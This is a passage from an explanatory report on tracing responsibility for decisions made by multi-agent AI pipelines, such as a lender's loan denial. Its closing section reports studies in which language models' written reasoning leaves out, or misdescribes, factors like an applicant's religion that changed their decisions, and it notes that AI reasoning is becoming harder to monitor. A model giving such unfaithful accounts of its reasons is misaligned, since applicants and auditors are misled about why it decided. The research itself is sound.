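degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other components that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A but-for cause has a k of 0 and a responsibility of 1. For this applicant k is 1, so the underwriter and the override each have a responsibility of 1/2. If a third component also had sufficient grounds to deny her, each would have 1/3. When a denial requires two components to agree, each is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total. They also don't measure moral fault, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out.

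The cryptocurrency study uses a 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. In the 2015 version, the test may hold other things at their actual values but may not change them. The cause is then the pair of components, and each is only part of it. Halpern knew of no convincing way to argue that one definition was right and thought the best anyone could do was show that it was useful. For a notice, the 2015 answer has the advantage of matching what the applicant has to do, which is clear up both problems.

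### Dividing credit over many reruns

Responsibility describes a single run, but the underwriter might give different answers on different runs. Suppose it recommends denial in 60% of reruns on the same file, while the override always fires. The procedure's second measure, credit, is the Shapley value with components in place of factors. It is calculated from the chance of denial under each combination of components. Assume for now that an application with no recommendation and no override is approved.

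| Components switched on | Chance of denial |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Underwriter only | 0.6 |
| Override only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

If the underwriter joins first, it raises the chance of denial by 0.6. If it joins second, it adds nothing, because the override has already made denial certain. Its credit is the average, 0.3. The override adds 1 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.7. Credits always add up to the difference in the chance of denial between the full pipeline and one with every component off, which is 1 in this case. A component can have negative credit, for example if it cancels denials that others recommend.

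It is still unclear which component this applicant "failed". She failed both equally if we measure responsibility, but mostly the override if we measure credit. Comment 7 was written long before either measure and doesn't settle which to use. Responsibility seems closer to its wording, since "failed" describes what happened to her application, and the underwriter did recommend denying it that time. A lender could use credit to decide which reason to list first, but a credit of 0.3 would be a weak reason for leaving income out. The 0.3 does reflect that the underwriter's objection was partly luck, since the underwriter would have raised none in 40% of reruns.

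### How the null policy changes the answer

Now suppose the lender's software denies any application that arrives without a recommendation. Switching the underwriter off then produces a denial, so the chance of denial with neither component on is 1 instead of 0. The other three rows of the table stay the same. The underwriter's credit falls from 0.3 to −0.2, and the override's from 0.7 to 0.2. The underwriter now appears to have helped the applicant, even though her file and both components are unchanged.

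Both calculations are correct. The original compares her denial with an approval. The new one compares it with a denial by default, so there is no difference to explain and the credits add up to zero. An engineer studying outages might want the second comparison. An applicant wants to know why the lender didn't approve her, so the stand-in used for a notice should be an output that raises no objection.

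The same issue arises outside lending. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. Mu and Najib also use the Shapley value, but assume that any agent outside the group under test does its best to prevent the outcome, which here means braking. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both brake. If "switched off" instead meant that a car wasn't on the road at all, neither car could crash alone and each would get 0.5.

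*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this criticism more generally. Researchers often justify the Shapley value with a proof that it is the only method with certain fair-sounding properties. But the calculation can be set up in many ways that give very different results, so the proof doesn't single out one answer. A null policy, like the reference profile in a credit notice, determines what the decision is compared with. The cryptocurrency study rightly states its null policies but gives no figures for how its main result would change under others.

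Removing a whole agent can also change how the remaining agents behave. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on crediting members of an agent team, warns that such removals shift the measurement. For instance, an underwriter that normally receives a fraud score might treat a blank as suspicious, and the test would then measure its reaction to the blank.

### Following one score along two paths

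The procedure's third measure is for a score that reaches the decision by more than one route. At the invented lender, the override reads the fraud score, and so does the underwriter. Because the pipeline is software, a tester can show each of them a different score. In symbols, Y(a, b) is the chance of denial when the rule reads score a and the underwriter reads score b. If the score rises from s to s′:

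direct effect = Y(s′, s) − Y(s, s)

indirect effect = Y(s, s′) − Y(s, s)

total effect = Y(s′, s′) − Y(s, s)

Suppose the underwriter denies 20% of the time when given a fraud score of 0.10 and 70% of the time when given 0.93, with the rest of the file unchanged.

| Score the rule reads | Score the underwriter reads | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.93 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.7 |
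| 0.93 | 0.93 | 1 |

The direct effect is 0.8, the indirect effect is 0.5, and the total effect is 0.8. The direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total because either route alone can lead to a denial.

A lender that takes its reasons from the underwriter's memo should worry about a large indirect effect. If the memo discusses only income, but the underwriter denies far more often after seeing a high fraud score, income is not the full reason for its recommendation.

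### The audit of a money-laundering pipeline

*Who Makes the Decision?* applied all three measures to a pipeline that looks for money laundering in Elliptic++, a dataset of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions. One statistical model gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets linked to it. One agent then investigates the transaction, and another retrieves relevant passages from six regulatory documents. A language model, the judge, decides whether to flag the transaction, and a gate cancels the flag if the passages the judge cites don't support it. Finally, an override flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores 0.90 or more, whatever the judge decided.

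The researchers used 120 cases. In 80 of them the transaction was legitimate, and half of those had high risk scores. The other 40, which they called hard cases, were transactions linked to wallets that the dataset labels as illicit, though only 8 of the 40 transactions were illicit themselves. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was already old in 2026. This is how much credit each component earned for flags:

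| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 0.554 | 0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate | 0.444 | 0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline's average probability of flagging a case was 0.587, so the override received about 94% of the credit. The judge received credit only on legitimate transactions, where every flag was a false alarm. The gate canceled most of those flags, so its credit was negative. An analyst who read the judge's text to learn why the pipeline had flagged a transaction would almost always have been reading about the wrong component.

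The credit assigned to the override doesn't show that it worked well. It fired on 4 of the 8 illicit transactions, and most of its credit on the hard cases came from flagging legitimate transactions. The researchers also tested the pipeline on 74 new transactions that the transaction model had scored as low-risk. The pipeline flagged 12 of the 26 illicit ones and 18 of the 48 legitimate ones, and every flag came from the override.

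In a separate test, the researchers varied the risk score they showed to the judge. Its verdict followed the score closely, but the final flag changed by only 0.037 on average, because the gate and the override determined it in nearly every case. With a different model as judge, the flag didn't change at all.

The study's initial runs were misleading because of a mistake that a lender could easily repeat. The researchers hadn't set a limit on how much text the language model could read at once, so the server set one and cut off longer prompts without warning. When they reran the 120 cases with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it returned one every time. Under the short limit, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's credit was positive instead of negative.

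The judge would have looked uninfluential from the credits alone, but it was often producing no verdict at all. A lender that finds zero credit for its underwriter should therefore check that the underwriter returned valid recommendations before concluding that its memos don't matter.

### Results that follow from the design

Some attribution results need no experiment. If a pipeline flags a case whenever the judge or the override calls for it, and the judge never does, the override must get all the credit and the judge none. The bottom row of the table follows from this. The researchers observed that the judge never flagged a hard case, and its credit of 0 adds nothing to that observation.

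Equal credit can be just as uninformative. Suppose a lender denies an application only when a language model acting as underwriter and a fixed rule both call for denial. The two will get equal credit for every denial, even if the model calls for denying 5% of applicants and the rule half of them, because neither can cause a denial alone. The model's vendor could truthfully advertise that the model received half the credit for every denial, but that share would reflect only how the lender had combined the two components.

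The study proves results of this kind before reporting any measurements, so that readers don't mistake them for empirical findings. Reruns provide new information when a component's answers vary, when one component can cancel another's effect, when two components matter only in combination, or when a score reaches the decision by several routes. The invented lender meets at least two of these conditions, since its underwriter gives inconsistent answers and reads the fraud score.

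### Two pipelines whose language model only wrote the report

The researchers also tested two published systems whose code is public. *OCR-APT* (2025) looks for cyberattacks in logs of computer activity. A statistical model flags suspicious clusters of events, and a language model writes reports that the system's developers describe as concise and human-like. Normally the language model receives only the flagged clusters, but the researchers gave it all 26 candidates from one dataset, of which 8 were malicious and 18 harmless.

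The language model reported every cluster as an attack, even after the researchers removed the wording about an alert from its instructions and asked directly whether each cluster was malicious or benign. The statistical model's selection therefore decided what counted as an attack, and the language model would have written equally alarming reports about harmless activity.

The other system, *RiskTagger* (2025), labels cryptocurrency addresses as suspected of money laundering and produces a report for auditors. Its language model grades how suspicious each address is, but the released code turns every grade into the same "suspicious" label. If the model finds no suspicion, the code drops the address without a label, and only a fixed rule can label an address as clean.

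The researchers tested 40 addresses, half of them attributed to the theft from the Bybit exchange and half presumed harmless. Rerunning the same inputs changed the grade for 21 of the 40, and adding false high-risk tags also changed 21 grades. The final label changed for at most 1 of the 20 addresses in each half. At a lender, this would be like an underwriting agent rating its concern as slight, moderate or severe when the software denies the application in all three cases.

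These tests were small, and the researchers used a small Llama model instead of the ones the developers had chosen. A stronger model might well recognize harmless activity in the first system, but it would not change the second system's fixed conversion from grades to labels.

### When one component acts before another

So far the invented lender's software has treated the underwriter and the override rule as equals. Suppose instead that it checks the rule first and uses the underwriter's recommendation only if the rule doesn't fire. With a fraud score of 0.93, the rule fires and the recommendation never takes effect. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

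Responsibility depends on how much of this story the analysis includes. In the simplest model, which records only who threw, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2, and by symmetry Billy gets the same. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility drops to 0. Suzy's rises to 1 if the test allows the assumption that Billy's rock would still have missed had she not thrown. If the test rules out that assumption because Billy never misses, her responsibility stays at 1/2.

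The order of two checks in the lender's code can determine whether income counts as a cause of the applicant's denial. If the rule acts first, the underwriter's responsibility is 0 and the applicant failed only the override. Credit is still 0.7 and 0.3, because the chance of denial under each combination hasn't changed.

*Who Makes the Decision?* shows the same disagreement in its own pipeline. The researchers used the stored answers to calculate what would happen if the override could also clear a flag that had passed the gate, provided every linked wallet scored below 0.50. In eight of the combinations of case and model, the gate had already canceled every flag, so the new power did not change the outcome, but the override still received a credit of −1/6 for it. The three components can join in six orders. When the order is judge, override, gate, the judge raises a flag and the override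 clears it before the gate can. The new power has no effect in the other five orders, so its average effect is −1/6.

The override's responsibility in these cases was zero, because the gate had acted first. The gate's responsibility fell from 1 to 1/2, because the override would now have cleared the flag even without the gate.

The researchers consider each measure correct for a different question. Responsibility measures what a component did on this occasion, and credit measures what it contributes across different configurations. A notice has to describe this occasion, so it should follow responsibility. Credit is more useful to a lender deciding which component to examine or replace. When the rule acts first, a notice that follows responsibility would be faithful without mentioning income, but the underwriter may still object to the applicant's income if she clears up the fraud score and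 reapplies. The lender could tell her about this separately, as a likely obstacle and not as a reason for this denial.

### What frozen evidence hides

Keeping the evidence fixed makes the reruns comparable, but it also means they don't test the agents that gathered the evidence. In the cryptocurrency study, the investigating agent had seen the risk scores, so its choice of evidence could reflect them even when the researchers hid the scores from the judge. In 17 of 154 investigations, one of the agent's tools also returned information derived from the dataset's correct answers. The credits therefore hold only for that evidence.

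At the invented lender, the frozen evidence would include the wrong income figure, $2,300, so every rerun would start from it. The procedure would divide the credit between the underwriter and the override without testing the intake agent. The lender could add the intake agent to the list of components, but it is hard to find a good null policy for an agent that reads documents. If "off" means the file contains no income, the rest of the pipeline will treat the application as incomplete.

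*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a better stand-in for the original step, which is a new attempt by the same agent. The method keeps the trace up to the chosen step, then has the agent redo that step and runs everything after it, many times. If the outcome often changes, the step mattered.

Rerunning a step also reruns every later step, so repeating an unimportant early step can seem to change the outcome when a later step actually changed it. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a retry still makes a statistically clear difference, because the outcome is settled after that point. The method found the decisive step in a simulated three-step run where Shah had made the middle step decisive.

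This method could uncover the misread payslip. Suppose that in the original case, with a low fraud score, the intake agent reads the payslip correctly in 19 out of 20 retries, and the underwriter always denies at $2,300 and approves at $3,200. Retrying the intake step would then usually lead to an approval, but retrying the underwriter with the $2,300 figure would not, so the method would correctly identify the intake agent. If the underwriter denied at $2,300 only 60% of the time, however, retrying it would also lead to an approval fairly often. The rule would then identify the underwriter, because it comes later, and the applicant would not learn about the misreading. The lender should look at every step where a retry makes a difference, not just the latest one.

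Retries don't help if the agent misreads the payslip every time. Shah's software also lets a tester replace a step's output by hand, so the lender could enter $3,200 and see the approval. But someone would first have to find the error by checking the payslip.

### What reruns cost and where they fail

With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional component doubles the number. The cryptocurrency study had three components and so needed only eight combinations. It saved further work by storing five of the judge's answers for each case and reusing them in every combination, which was possible because the judge's input doesn't show whether the gate or the override is on. The invented lender's underwriter, however, takes the other models' scores as input, so switching one of those models off means running the underwriter again.

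*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows how much work this can take. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of an agent, such as planning, memory and tool use, and the whole project took more than 32,000 evaluations across two kinds of question and several models. Planning received negative credit, meaning that on average the agent answered better without it. A step in which the agent reviews its own work got almost no credit on one kind of question and considerably more on the other. So the credits a lender calculates for car loans may not apply to mortgages.

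Lenders can reduce the number of runs by sampling only some of the orders in which components could join, as Shah does within a fixed budget. Shah also runs the model afresh each time because reusing stored answers would make the results look more certain than they are. Naudot and colleagues did reuse stored answers. With either approach, using only a few repeats can hide inconsistency from the lender. For example, an underwriter that denies 60% of the time will deny in all of five reruns about 8% of the time.

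Even an exact repeat may be impossible. According to Shah, models that run on a supplier's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the server processes several customers' requests together. A model on the lender's own computer can repeat its answers exactly if it handles one request at a time from a fixed random seed. Tools with real-world effects are another obstacle, and Shah's method excludes them. If each rerun ordered a new credit report, for example, the test could add inquiries to the applicant's record and lower her score.

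Routine denials require fewer reruns. Checking whether a fixed rule fired takes no model runs. If the rule didn't fire and only the underwriter objected, rerunning the underwriter a few times is enough to show whether it is consistent.

### Letting a language model choose what to test

The methods above follow a fixed plan. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system for explaining the behavior of simulated cars in which a language model decides what to try. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the model can tell a driving simulator to remove another car, add one, make a car act differently from a chosen moment on, or report what a car was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each result and can continue for up to ten rounds.

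In one scenario, car 0 moved to the left lane. When the language model removed car 1 in the simulator, car 0 stayed in its lane. The model then put car 1 back and forced car 0 to stay in its lane, which made the drive slower and less safe. It concluded that car 1 had blocked car 0's path. Without the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 gave a plausible but wrong explanation, that car 1 had moved ahead and created space.

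Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios with up to five cars. Another language model rated how well each explanation matched one the researchers had written. Access to the simulator raised the average rating for all five models, by 8% to 18%. That probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers counted only the best-rated draft from each session. For three of the five models, the explanations also made the rating model worse at predicting a car's next action.

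A lender that wanted something similar would need a simulator of its pipeline. The 2025 version of the paper by Gyevnár and colleagues requires only that a tester can override an agent's choices and continue from a given point. Lenders have an advantage over carmakers because the whole decision takes place in software, with no road to model. But they may not have saved the state of the pipeline at each step. If a fraud score comes from another firm, the lender may be unable to get a new score for an altered application. The supplier of the underwriter's language model may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant complains.

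In the AXIS scenarios where a car behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored its behavior. They seemed to assume that every driver was sensible and never tried making one act otherwise. A language model investigating the denial could likewise assume that the intake agent had read $2,300 correctly from the payslip, and test only what the underwriter did with the figure. The lender should therefore require certain tests every time, including one that replaces each extracted figure with a fresh reading of the original document.

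## Keeping a record of the run, and what can be learned from it alone

A lender can rerun a case only if it stored enough of the original run to start from. A detailed trace might make the rerun unnecessary, if someone could read the reasons directly from it. Either way, the lender has to choose what to store before it knows which applicants will ask questions.

### What the trace must hold

For the applicant whose payslip the intake agent misread, a full trace would contain these entries:

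| Entry | Example from her file |
|---|---|
| Each component's exact input | The payslip image that the intake agent received |
| Each component's exact output | The intake agent's reading, "monthly income: 2,300" |
| Versions and settings | The underwriter's model, instructions and random seed |
| Retrieved text | The page of lending policy that the underwriter read |
| Tool results | Her credit report as it stood that day |
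| Rules that fired | None |
| Rules checked that did not fire | The override, with her fraud score of 0.10 and the cutoff of 0.90 |

Only the payslip image exposes the error, because every later entry is consistent with the wrong figure. An employee who compares the image with the agent's reading will see the mistake in seconds. Without the image, the trace would look the same as one for someone who really earns $2,300.

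The lender should keep both the applicant's original upload and the exact image the model received. If software shrank the photo before the agent read it, the original may be legible, and only the smaller copy would explain the misreading.

Rules that didn't fire are easy to leave out of the trace because nothing happened. But if the override rule has no entry, the lender can't tell whether it let the applicant through, failed to run, or had a different cutoff that month. If the entry gives the score and the cutoff, the lender can rule out the override without a rerun.

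Restarting a run partway through requires more than a list of messages. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, wanted to replay failed runs that other researchers had published, but the logs held only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save the system's state at each step, including the earlier messages sent to the model and the browsing history. A lender that starts saving this information only after an applicant complains will not have it for the run that applicant is complaining about.

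### What the current standard leaves out

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software records its activity, is developing a common format for recording what agents do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the data source, the random seed, the model requested and the model used. The last two can differ, for example when a lender requests "gpt-4" and the supplier runs a particular dated version.

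However, the agent's instructions and the messages it received are optional fields that a company must switch on. A lender that kept the default settings would record that the intake agent ran and which model it used, but not what it read. The standard operations include calling a model, using a tool and retrieving text, but not checking a fixed rule, so the lender would have to design its own entry for the override. The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by August 21.

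### What builders want from a record

Naik and colleagues' interviews with 13 builders suggest why companies may not keep full traces from the start. One builder wanted to see what an agent knew when it made each decision, because that is where errors could enter. Another wanted to know what information the agents fetched, how they picked their tools and how they interacted. But the second builder also said developers tend to think about transparency only after something goes wrong: "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them".

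A third builder described the "catch-22" in the paper's title. Businesses need transparency to trust a system over the long term, but early customers mostly want proof that it works. By the time customers ask for records, they may already depend on a system that doesn't keep any.

The builders also disagreed about whom transparency is for. Some thought it too early to show users the system's inner workings and wanted debugging tools first, while others wanted to tell users plainly what the system can't do. Those who worked under compliance rules wanted to follow an answer back to the data behind it. Naik and colleagues warn that these aims can conflict, because the detail a developer needs may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for users may omit what an auditor needs. A lender can avoid much of this conflict by keeping one full trace and summarizing it differently for each audience.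 The interviewees mostly described tools for their own work, so the study can't show what a rejected applicant would want from the record.

### Asking a language model to find the error

An expert needs about half an hour to read a long trace, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model and asking which agent and which step caused a failure. This usually takes much less computation than rerunning the case many times.

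*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts labeled the "decisive error" in each failure, which is the earliest error that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

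The best 2025 result for naming the agent was 53.5%, achieved by showing GPT-4o the whole log at once. The best for naming the step was 14.2%, achieved by showing it the log one step at a time. The table compares these results with those for Claude Opus 5, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues published in October 2026 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short logs have up to 10 steps, and the long ones up to 130.

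| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

That is a large improvement in little more than a year, but the test was small. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. If so, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of the 28 long logs, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 54%. Two other models found the right step slightly more often than Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra in short logs (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 in long ones (39.3%), each by a single log. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training.

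The 82.1% is less impressive than it looks because the web-browsing agent makes more of the decisive errors in the long logs than any other agent, so a model can often name the right agent without finding the error. Gemma 4B, a very small model, named the right agent in 60.7% of the long logs but the right step in only 7.1%. A lender needs to know the step, because it can't tell which of the applicant's figures is wrong if it knows only that the intake agent made a mistake.

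Part of the difficulty is missing information. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably traced from such logs. Their new benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete traces of 220 failures. An agent that could search these traces named the right step in 30% of cases, but in only 17% without the inputs and the background information about each system. When it had the full traces and could also rerun parts of the case, it named the right step in 33%.

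Methods trained on labeled failures can do much better, but mainly on errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple text classifier that found the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures with planted errors. It found the right step in 27.1% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, although the smaller set also gave it less to learn from. With the content words masked, it still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so planted errors probably differ from the surrounding text in form as well as meaning. A lender that tests its log reader by planting wrong incomes may therefore get a much better score than it would on real misreadings.

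### Whether experts agree on one step

Low scores may also reflect doubtful labels. The experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own choices and settled these cases by discussion. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 chose the labeled step in 53% of the cases with clear labels and 7% of those with uncertain ones.

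In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs to three experts, who worked independently and could flag as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Some of this disagreement probably reflects how strict each expert was. But the experts also had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For instance, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

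Experts agreed more when they had to choose one step. Before they discussed their choices, the TraceElephant labelers' agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In et al. think it is a mistake to search for a single responsible step. They recommend asking several models from different companies and ranking the steps by how many models flag each one.

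Even the definitions can lead to different answers for the same file. Suppose the lender adds an agent that must compare each payslip with the applicant's bank statement, and this agent misses the discrepancy. Under the Who&When definition, the intake agent is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have changed the outcome. Under the TraceElephant definition, the checking agent is responsible, because the case was still recoverable until that agent failed to do its job. The lender has to decide which agent to repair, but the applicant doesn't need to know, because "We recorded your monthly income as $2,300" would help her in either case.

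### Testing a guess by changing the run

A model's guess about the responsible step can sound convincing and still be wrong. DoVer, the method that Ma and colleagues developed, tests the guess by intervention:

1. A language model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, since agents often start again with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
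3. It rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. The system restores its saved state and runs three times from there with the change in place.

The guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carry out the change but make little or no further progress. In one refuted case, the model's guess was that the run failed because the web-browsing agent hadn't found a file, but the agent had already opened that file. Telling the agent to open it again made no difference.

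Across the 234 attempts in the three sets of web tasks, DoVer validated 49 guesses and refuted 46. Another 16 attempts brought partial progress, and the remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't do what the new instruction required. About half of the guesses with a clear result were therefore wrong. GPT-4o made these guesses, and a newer model would probably do better, but a lender still shouldn't base a notice on an untested guess.

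A validated guess shows that the change repairs the outcome, but it doesn't show that the original step was faulty. Telling the intake agent to read the payslip again might get the invented applicant approved, but telling the underwriter to accept any income above $2,000 would too. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. If the lender treated every change that led to approval as proof of an error, it could blame an underwriter that was correctly following policy.

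### Asking about one part of a decision

The lender can also use the trace to answer a narrower question. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) introduces A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about particular aspects of agents' actions. These include which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behavior. The benchmark also covers actions in successful runs.

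In the paper's main example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it canceled, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. A method that looks for the single most important step would have to choose between them. Similarly, asking which policy led to the underwriter's denial would point to the income requirement. The lender could find the error by instead asking where the income figure came from, which would point to the intake agent's reading of the payslip.

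Liu and colleagues answer these questions with small open models, which don't need access to the model that acted. Each model compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as going ahead without committing to that value. It then ranks the earlier steps by how strongly they affect this comparison and how relevant they are to the question. If three of these models disagree about the top step, a language model chooses among their leading candidates. The system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tested.

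Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources they both checked, which suggests that narrower questions have clearer answers. But they were checking labels that software had already proposed, which makes agreement easier than labeling from scratch. Liu and colleagues also note that their method traces the visible history, not the model's internal computation. It can find where the figure 2,300 entered the file, but not whether it changed the underwriter's decision.

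A lender doesn't have to guess where a figure came from. If the intake agent labels every number it extracts with the document's name and the position on the page, and each later component passes that label along, an employee can trace 2,300 back to the payslip with a simple lookup. A language model would still be useful for tracing phrases such as "limited capacity to absorb the monthly payment", which no longer contain the number.

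### Denials in which nothing went wrong

Most of this research aims to repair systems and starts from a failed task, usually one with a known correct answer. In *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, for example, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems built from fixed steps and conditional rules, which resemble a lender's pipeline more closely than a team of web-browsing agents does. Their software sorts failures into 16 causes, such as "poor prompt design", then edits the system, and it repaired 71.3% of the failures they tested. A diagnosis of "poor prompt design" gives an applicant nothing to act on, though an engineer can use it to fix the system.

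A second applicant really does earn $2,300 a month. The intake agent reads her payslip correctly, the underwriter applies the $2,800 requirement, and the lender denies the loan. She is owed reasons just as much as the first applicant, but no step was faulty. A language model told that something went wrong may name a harmless step anyway. The lender often can't tell in advance which kind of case it has, because both traces contain the same figure and the same recommendation.

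One precaution is to hide the outcome from whoever reads the trace. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check agents' logs against a fixed list of requirements without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Losing track of established facts was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. A lender could run similar checks on approvals and denials, including whether each extracted figure matches the original document. This would catch the error in the first applicant's file without assuming that the second's contains one.

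If the file passes these checks, how much the trace can explain depends on the component. An employee can recompute the result of a fixed rule by hand from the stored score and cutoff. With the stored inputs and the right version of the credit model, the lender can reproduce the credit score and calculate what lowered it. For the underwriter, the trace contains dozens of facts and a recommendation, but it doesn't establish which facts determined the recommendation. The only direct account of that is whatever the underwriter wrote about its own reasons.

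## Judging whether the agents' own written reasons can be used

Three kinds of text in a lender's files can look like reasons for a denial. A language-model underwriter may write out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict, then attach a short justification to the verdict, such as "monthly income of $2,300 is insufficient for this loan". Later, another agent may write a summary for the applicant from attribution scores, the numbers that a method such as SHAP gives each factor. Copying one of these texts into a notice takes almost no work, while finding the reasons by experiment can take hundreds of reruns.

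The reasoning is most likely to be faithful, because the model writes it before the verdict and can use it to decide. A justification written after the verdict cannot change it. The agent that writes the summary had no part in the decision, so the summary is faithful only if the scores are right and the agent reports them correctly.

### What the reasoning omits

Researchers usually test reasoning by adding something to a model's input that changes its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the addition was a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and test questions with planted answers differ greatly from loan files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning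 Models* (2026) reports that the rate also varies with where and how the addition reaches the model, so a lender can't rely on a rate measured in someone else's experiment.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 résumés and 1,500 university applications. For each task, another language model read 30 sample files and proposed factors that might affect the decision. The researchers then made two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without, and compared the decisions. They called a factor unverbalized if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

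Two loan files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A lender that took its reasons from the rejection would have written "debt-to-income ratio", and nobody reading the file would have questioned it.

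Other unverbalized factors in the loan task included gender, which favored women in five of the seven models, and a formal writing style, which raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two models. All the effects on loans were between 1.5 and 6 points, so for most applicants the omitted factor made no difference. The models also openly cited many of the factors that influenced them. Because each version of a file got only one response, any single flip, including the one about religion, could be chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of files, so it doesn't show which applicants were given wrong reasons.

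Even when the reasoning mentions a factor, it may misdescribe the factor's role. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up applicants' demographics, but in the loan task it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted a dismissal like this as a mention, so their method can't show whether the dismissal was true.

The written steps may also have little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. When the prompt contained a cue, usually no step changed that chance much, including the steps that mentioned the cue. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question. In every model tested except GPT-4o, the reasoning stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed. The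 underwriter's reasoning about a borderline applicant might therefore read much the same whether it ended in approval or denial.

A mistake in the reasoning can be equally misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that write down a wrong step, never correct it, and still reach the right answer. An employee who finds an error in the underwriter's reasoning could therefore blame that error for a denial it didn't cause.

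Many lenders won't see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI was giving customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A lender can't assume that a summary is faithful, any more than it can assume that the full reasoning is. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

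### What the justification omits

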